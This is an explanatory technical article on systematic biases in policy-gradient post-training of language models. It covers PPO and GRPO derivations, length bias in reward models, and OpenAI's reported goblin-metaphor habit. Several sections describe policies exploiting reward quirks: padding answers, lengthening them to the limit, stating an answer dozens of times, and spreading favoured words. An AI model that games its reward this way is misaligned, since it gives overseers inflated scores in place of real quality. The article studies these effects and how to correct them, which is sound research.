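# Systematic biases in policy-gradient post-training of language models

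## Policy-gradient training and the meaning of bias

Policy-gradient training is a way to improve a language model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The trainer has the model answer a question several times, grades the answers, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-graded answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of worked examples. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the basic form of the method, called REINFORCE. Developers of language models first used policy-gradient training to fit models to human preferences, and later to train them on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

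A single grade adjusts the probability of every token in an answer, often thousands of them, so training can change much besides correctness. After training, some models have been wordier, used particular words more often, or been less able to find rare solutions that they used to find. Some of these changes come from the grade itself, and others from the short calculation that turns grades into parameter updates.

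### Tokens, the policy and the reward

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the software draws one token at random from that distribution. In reinforcement learning a rule for choosing actions is a policy, so the model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

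$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation as an unusually simple decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token appended. The reward $R(x,y)$ arrives only when the response ends.

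That reward can come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between two responses to the same question. It learns to score responses to fit those choices. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$ for question $x$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. The formula depends only on the gap, so the overall level of the scores is arbitrary.

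The alternative is an automatic check, which gives a verifiable reward. For mathematics, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, so trainers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model being trained from drifting away from a fixed reference model. A rule-based check doesn't become unreliable in this way, so they drop the penalty. The two sources can also be combined. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm described below, used a reward model whose training labels came from checking answers by rule.

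### The policy gradient and the baseline

The objective is the average reward over questions and over the policy's own responses, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. Its gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in parameter space along which average reward rises fastest. For a single question,

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. The way out is the score identity, $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is just the rule for differentiating a logarithm, rearranged. Putting it into the sum gives

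$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so we can estimate it from a few samples. Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the score of the response. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely, not a grade. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens, and the same reward multiplies each of them.

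This estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. In *Lecture 20* of a University of Toronto course, Grosse and Ba show that adding a constant to every reward changes the update from each sample, even though the task stays the same. If wrong answers earn 0 and right ones earn 1, sampling a wrong answer has no effect, and sampling a right one makes it more likely. If they earn 10 and 11, every sampled answer becomes more likely, the wrong ones almost as much as the right ones. If they earn −10 and −9, every sampled answer becomes less likely.

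The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward. It leaves the average update where it was because the score has mean zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Because the probabilities always sum to 1, giving every answer the same reward produces an average update of zero. As an example, a model with one parameter $z$ gives the right answer with probability $\sigma(z)$ and the wrong answer otherwise. When the two are equally likely, the score is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. With rewards of 11 and 10, a single sample gives an update of +5.5 or −5.0. These average to the true gradient, +0.25, but half the samples give an update with the wrong sign and 20 times the correct size. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward makes the update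 exactly +0.25 for either sample.

Subtracting the baseline from the reward gives the advantage, $A=R-b$. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The baseline is usually the average reward for the question, though this does not always give the least noise. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that the optimal baseline is an average that weights each reward by the squared size of the response's score. This equals the plain average only when right and wrong responses move the model about equally, which may not hold in language models because wrong responses are often longer.

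The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled response. The leave-one-out baseline, which averages the rewards of the *other* responses to the same question, meets this condition.

### PPO and GRPO

Generating responses is slow, so trainers like to take several update steps from one batch. After the first step the samples come from a policy that no longer exists. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the method of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handles this with the probability ratio

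$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that wrote the samples. The method then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

in which clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. A common setting is $\epsilon=0.2$. At the first step every ratio is 1 and the gradient of this expression is the ordinary policy gradient.

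Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the old policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat above that. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Clipping is one-sided because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If a token with positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient is not zero and the update can raise the probability again. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping removes an incentive but does not limit the probability itself. The probability can still leave the range from 0.08 to 0.12, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens change it too.

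Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the policy worse than it began. For language models, clipping has the drawback of restraining unlikely tokens more than likely ones.

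PPO takes its advantages from a value network, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it has to judge every token when only the last one receives a grade. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without it. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ from the old policy, grades them $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and maximizes

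$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big\}\right]$$

with

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The expectation is over questions and sampled groups. The factor $1/G$ averages over the responses in a group, and $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens within one response, so each token of a long response counts for less. The PPO term inside the braces has one ratio per token but a single advantage for the whole response. The last term is a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The advantage uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the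 model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, set $\beta$ to 0.04, and updated the policy once per batch of samples. With one update, every ratio is still 1 when the software computes the gradient, so clipping can hardly have affected that run. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K.

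### Three things that "bias" can mean

Reward bias is a fault in the objective. The update correctly raises average reward, but the reward depends partly on something other than quality. If a reward model gives a slightly higher score for each additional paragraph, even an exact gradient will teach the policy to add paragraphs, and better gradient estimates will only teach it faster.

Estimator bias is the difference between the average update and the true gradient of the objective, $\nabla J(\theta)$. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) gives the standard definition: an estimator $\hat g$ is unbiased when $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\nabla J(\theta)$. Averaging more batches reduces the noise in the update but not the bias. The derivation of the policy gradient doesn't require dividing by the length of a response or by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Liu and colleagues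 conclude that neither division belongs in the objective.

The word can mislead, though, in at least two ways. The same paper on max@K gradients classes the group-mean baseline as biased, because the mean includes the response's own reward. Formally that is right. But Han and Hu, like Liu and colleagues, show that the result differs from the leave-one-out update only by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. With four responses every update comes out at three quarters of its proper size and in the proper direction, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. (Han and Hu add a warning: once an algorithm clips token-level ratios, the weighted scores no longer average to zero, and then the group mean generally does introduce a bias that no learning rate can absorb.)

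An estimator is biased only relative to a stated objective. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) interprets GRPO's division by the standard deviation as maximizing a transformed reward. Decugis and colleagues derive that reward for GRPO without clipping or length weighting. With rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, it is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the share of responses to a question that are correct. The same update is therefore biased if the goal is to maximize the average of $p$, but exact if the goal is to maximize the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Asking whether anyone wants the second goal is usually more useful than asking whether the update is biased.

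A third kind of bias appears when the reward is right and the gradient exact. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns the network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. With exact gradients, the push on a token's logit equals the token's probability times its advantage. Consider a single choice among three tokens, two of them correct, with average reward 0.7 at the start and one step of size 1:

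| Token | Reward | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.600 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| B | 1 | 0.100 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| C | 0 | 0.300 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

Average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.77, as it should. Token B is as correct as token A, but it loses probability even though its logit rises, because A's logit rises six times as much. Over many such steps, the policy narrows towards whichever correct answer it already favoured.

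The optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into parameter steps, can also have lopsided effects. Plain gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices for language models, divide each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the gradients and the divisor both grow tenfold, so the steps barely change. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana and Simoni, 2026) derives this insensitivity for GRPO-style methods. The paper also finds that momentum, which carries the direction of recent steps into the next one, can push the policy past the clipping range when training takes repeated steps on the same samples.

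The softmax and the optimizer can also interact. Lowering the probability of a sampled token slightly raises the probability of every other token, including tokens that no response contained. Decugis and colleagues show that these side effects cancel when the advantages in a group sum to zero. When the sum is negative, a net upward push remains on unsampled tokens. Under plain gradient ascent, this push is proportional to each token's probability, so it is close to zero for rare tokens. Adam rescales it so that every unsampled token moves by about the same amount, however improbable it was.

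Adam's effect on rare tokens also appears outside reinforcement learning. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes a toy model of word frequencies with 5,000 tokens, started at the correct probabilities. After 300,000 steps of Adam, the rare tokens had less probability than their true frequency, whereas plain gradient descent stayed within about 4% on average. The model is far simpler than a language model in training, but nothing in it except the optimizer could have moved the probabilities off target.

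### Why a biased update can still improve the policy

A small step $\eta$ in a direction $u$ changes average reward by roughly $\eta\,u\cdot\nabla J$, so any direction less than a right angle from the gradient raises average reward if the step is short enough. Williams's original analysis already had this form. *EE227C Final*, a student paper, quotes his inequality, which states that the inner product of the average REINFORCE update with the true gradient is never negative. If each parameter has its own positive learning rate, the average update no longer points along the gradient, but the inequality still holds because the inner product is a sum of squares with positive weights.

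PPO relies on a similar argument. Its ratio corrects for the changed probability of each token but not of the text before it, so after the first step the gradient of even the unclipped objective generally differs from $\nabla J$. Han and Hu explain that PPO still works because the objective is a linear approximation to average reward around the old policy, and a new policy that increases the approximation also increases the actual average reward, as long as it stays close to the old one.

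Trainers also accept bias deliberately to reduce noise. In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, the unbiased update without a baseline was either +5.5 or −5.0. An update that was always +0.19 would be biased, since the true gradient is 0.25, but anyone training a model would prefer it. The gains in *DeepSeekMath* came from an objective with both of the divisions that Liu and colleagues object to. However, a positive inner product guarantees improvement only in average reward. Two updates can raise average reward equally but differ in how long the responses become, which questions the model gets better at answering, and how many different solutions it still produces.

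### Four responses to one question

For example, suppose a model answers one question four times, and an automatic check scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The correct answers have 100 and 400 tokens, and the wrong ones have 200 and 800.

The mean reward is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 away from it. The standard deviation, in the form that Shen and colleagues use, which divides by $G$, is $\sqrt{(4\times0.25)/4}=0.5$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ gets 0.58, and advantages of ±0.87 in place of ±1.)

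| Response | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Correct, long | 400 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

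## Reward models that score longer answers higher

Suppose a reward model, in place of the automatic check, scores the four responses above. It still gives correct answers 1 point more than wrong ones, but it also adds 0.001 for every token. The correct responses now score 1.1 and 1.4 and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.875. Measured from that mean, the long correct response has an advantage of +0.525 and the short one only +0.225. The wrong response of 800 tokens gets −0.075, so training barely discourages it, while the wrong response of 200 tokens gets −0.675. This is purely reward bias. (Responses can also grow longer under verifiable rewards, but for a different reason.)

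### How much of the reward gain was length

By 2023 several groups had noticed that training on human preferences lengthens responses, and most attributed this to PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets, each with its own reward model. WebGPT contains questions with long answers that people compared in pairs. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD contains conversations with two replies written by a language model, one of which it was prompted to make unhelpful.

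Responses became longer on all three datasets, and the average reward rose. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped the responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. If the policy had learned to write better answers, they should score higher than earlier answers of the same length.

| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of gain not due to length |
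|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is the least reliable, because few responses from before and after training fell into the same length bin. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, but the share was still only 15%. Stack may look better partly because its responses were already close to the length limit, so there was little to gain from writing more.

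The next experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. The reward peaked at a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell linearly on either side. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the trained policies' responses with responses from the models before PPO. The policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

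The simulated annotators may also favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues concede, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight responses from the model before PPO gave longer answers on WebGPT than the length-trained policy did (141 tokens against 118), yet these won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with plausible detail. Without the penalty, the policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack.

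### Why the blame fell on the reward model

Singhal and colleagues tried changing PPO by using a stronger KL penalty, adding a length penalty, rescaling rewards, and replacing overlong responses with others from the batch. Most of these changes gave shorter responses than ordinary PPO. But responses still grew longer in every run that trained successfully, which suggests that PPO was not the cause of the lengthening. These runs also ended with less reward than ordinary PPO, and length still accounted for about the same share of the gain in reward. Penalizing or removing long responses often stopped the reward from rising at all.

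The reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. In the preference data, the longer answer was preferred in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, respectively. Training the reward models therefore amplified a mild preference for longer answers.

One study tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair over successive passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. Where the gap was large, the longer response usually scored higher, including in pairs that the model ranked incorrectly. Length was easy for the model to learn, and a small set of easy pairs seems to have dominated the training.

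Changing the preference data gave mixed results. On Stack, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and beat ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons. The same balancing left the WebGPT reward model with 52.6% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation between length and reward only from 0.67 to 0.62.

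Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same preference for length in 4,000 responses that they scored with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They jointly trained two reward models whose combined score predicted people's choices. The large model had 7 billion parameters. The small one had 560 million and received input with random noise added, so it could learn little beyond crude features such as length. Because the small model already captured length, encoding it in the large model did less to improve the combined prediction. They then discarded the small model and ran PPO with the large one alone.

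### From a slight preference to 200 extra tokens

A KL penalty might seem enough to keep a slight length preference harmless. The usual objective with such a penalty is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

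Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to 1. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescaled. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Shen, Zheng and colleagues used, a score 0.1 higher multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

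Now let the reward be a quality score plus $s$ times the length $\ell$, with quality unrelated to length. If the reference policy's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal policy's lengths have density

$$p^*(\ell)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{s\,\ell}{\beta}\Big)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\ell-\mu-s\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

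Completing the square gives the second form. The distribution is still normal with the same variance, but its mean has shifted by $s\sigma^2/\beta$.

If the reward slope is $s=0.001$ per token, the standard deviation of length is 100 tokens and $\beta=0.05$, the average length shifts by $0.001\times10{,}000/0.05=200$ tokens, so a policy that averaged 250 tokens would average 450. In the Bradley–Terry model, this slope means that of two equally good answers, people choose one that is 100 tokens longer 52.5% of the time. This slight preference moves the average length by two standard deviations. The shift is proportional to the variance of length, so doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the shift.

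The formula gives the end point of training under a constant slope, and actual runs can differ from it considerably. It predicts that tripling $\beta$ cuts the growth in length to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD, from 35 to 38. PPO stops after a limited number of steps and may not have reached the optimum. The slope may also vary with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve to a reward model's scores, which rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A flatter curve produces a smaller shift in length. With a constant slope and no KL penalty, the formula would give no finite optimum, and only the limit on response length would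 stop the growth.

### Reward models in 2026

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the length preference. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. For each problem in a set from GSM8K, they prepared a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one, nearly three times as long. They counted how often each reward model scored the short and verbose correct solutions above the wrong one. A model without length bias should do equally well with both versions.

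They also tried a correction inside the reward model. A reward model computes its score from its activations, a long list of internal numbers. The researchers averaged the activations for verbose solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to a vector $p$ of length 1, which points in the direction of verbosity. They then computed the score for each new response from $h-(p^\top h)\,p$, which is the response's activations $h$ with the part along $p$ removed.

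| Reward model | Accuracy, short version (%) | Accuracy, verbose version (%) | Verbose version, corrected (%) | Length correlation | Length correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 0.369 | 0.441 |
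| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 0.267 | 0.305 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% on the verbose version reflects only length. The four newer models erred in the opposite direction, more often scoring a wrong solution above a correct one when the correct one was wordy.

The last two columns show the correlation between score and length on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models. The correlation is positive for all five models, which seems to contradict the lower scores that four of them give to verbose solutions. This may be partly because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. Prompts that need long answers may also tend to get high-scoring ones, which would produce a positive correlation even without length bias. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within a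 prompt matters more for training.

By that measure, the newer models do much better than those of 2023. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions and found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 between length and score within prompts, which their correction reduced to 0.04. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though with different prompts and policies. A correlation of 0.10 can still matter. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, it corresponds to a slope of 0.001 per token, the value used in the calculation above.

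The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a GSM8K problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the older DeBERTa model.

### A critic as the reward

A reward that favours short answers can distort training just as badly. In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues froze the value network, or critic, from a PPO run on mathematics and continued training a 4-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty. The only reward was the critic's final prediction of whether the response was correct.

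The critic scored a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (correlation −0.43). In an early run with the raw score, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points.

To correct this, the researchers measured how the score changed with length, separately for correct and wrong responses. They averaged the two trends into a curve and subtracted it from the score. Four runs subtracted different amounts of the curve. The strength in the table is the spread of the correction among responses to one question, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and wrong responses. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

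| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in length | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

With no correction the policy shortened its responses, and with the largest correction it lengthened them. Three of the four runs ended below the starting accuracy. The exact figures deserve little weight because the runs lasted for different numbers of steps and a test with 30 problems is noisy, but the change from shorter to longer responses is harder to dismiss. By the end of the last run, 97% of responses were hitting the length limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times, compared with fewer than two at the start.

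Li and colleagues stopped the drift with a threshold, giving a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeded a fixed value and 0 otherwise. Above the threshold, a higher score does not increase the reward, so adjusting response length brings little benefit. Over more than 300 steps, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Accuracy averaged 41.1% over four test sets, against 41.8% for ordinary PPO with checked answers. When the threshold was applied to the uncorrected score, responses still became 20% shorter in 100 steps. The method depends on checked answers, since the critic was trained on 563,200 of them. The experiment covers only one small model on mathematics.

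### Ways to take length out of the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a constant $c$ times the length from the reward. In the calculation above it replaces the slope $s$ by $s-c$, so it works perfectly if $c$ equals $s$. With $c=0.002$ and $s=0.001$, the average length would shift by 200 tokens in the other direction. A single constant also can't match a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens: a penalty large enough for short responses is too large for long ones. (It can have side effects on other features of the responses as well.)

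Regression on length replaces the constant with an estimate, predicting the score from length alone and subtracting that prediction. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2025) fits a separate line around each response, using other responses of similar length. When Fein and colleagues tried this method on general instructions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled prompts. Within prompts, however, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for the three Skywork models the correlation changed from positive to negative.

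Zhao and colleagues built the regression into the training of the reward model. A small network learns to predict a response's score from its length alone. The reward model then trains on the preference data with a penalty for scores that correlate with those predictions, and training alternates between the two every eight steps. With a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 57% to 66% on pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the reward model picked the best of eight responses, its picks averaged 125 tokens instead of 148, and won more often in a comparison that adjusts for length. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the reward model with PPO, where the policy has many more steps in which to exploit any remaining length preference.

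Any regression on length can remove real differences in quality along with the bias. In the September 2026 experiment, the critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those at the length limit, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.14. Most of the trend therefore reflected accuracy, and subtracting all of it would have raised the scores of long wrong answers. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues fitted their curve separately for correct and wrong responses.

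Causal regularization makes a similar distinction during reward model training. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from the requirement that a response's score should stay the same if only its length had been different. Nobody can observe the same response at another length, so they enforce a weaker condition that follows from this requirement, that scores should be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into length bins and add a penalty to the training loss for every pair of bins whose scores are distributed differently. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and can therefore detect differences in spread as well as in the average. In one version, the bins mix all responses. In the conditional version, the penalty applies separately to the responses people preferred and those they rejected, so preferred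 responses can still score higher on average even if they also tend to be longer. Policies trained with PPO on either version generally achieved higher win rates at a given length than those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

### When people want the longer answer

One objection to all of these methods is that longer answers are sometimes better. Zhao and colleagues raise this about their own work, noting that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one and that some users ask for detail. The right correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero. The near-chance accuracy of the balanced WebGPT reward model fits this view, since it could mean that length was a real signal of quality, but it could equally mean that the model had learned nothing except length.

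The objection is valid, but it doesn't justify a reward that rises steadily with length. The calculated shift is 200 tokens whether the 52.5% preference is an error or a real taste. People who like slightly more detail than the reference policy gives don't want answers to keep getting longer, so a reward model that continues the same slope beyond the lengths in its training data will score answers too highly when they are longer than people want.

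Fein and colleagues aim for two answers of equal quality to score the same whatever their length, which is a better target than zero correlation between length and score. An answer could then still score higher for the useful things it adds. In mathematics, a researcher can test this by padding a correct solution and scoring it again. Testing it on an open-ended question is much harder because the extra sentences may be the reason one answer is better, and somebody has to judge whether they are.

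## The reward that made OpenAI's models mention goblins

A reward can also favour something that nobody would think to check, such as a particular word. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward of this kind led the company's models to start putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message). The prompt for the Nerdy personality described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow such prompts, and the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher when a response mentioned a creature.

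### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. (The habit may be older. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year by the time OpenAI explained it in April 2026.)

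The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the other 97.5%.

Some of this could come from the prompt alone, since a request for playful language invites whimsical metaphors. But mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

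Comparing responses to the same task is the right test, as it was for length. But the percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the advantage, which affects how fast the word spreads. The comparison also can't show that the word itself raised the score. Responses with goblins may have been more playful throughout, which is what OpenAI meant to reward. The word would become more likely either way, because the update reinforces every token of a high-scoring response. A researcher could separate the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the response again.

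### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it.

This pattern could arise because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt usually changes its probability after other prompts too. Suppose 0.5% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of other responses mention a goblin, and training multiplies the odds of a mention by ten in both settings. The rates become 4.8% and 0.1%. The Nerdy rate rises by far more percentage points, but both rates rise roughly tenfold.

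The same pattern would appear if some other part of the training favoured mentions of creatures under every prompt. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention creatures under other prompts.

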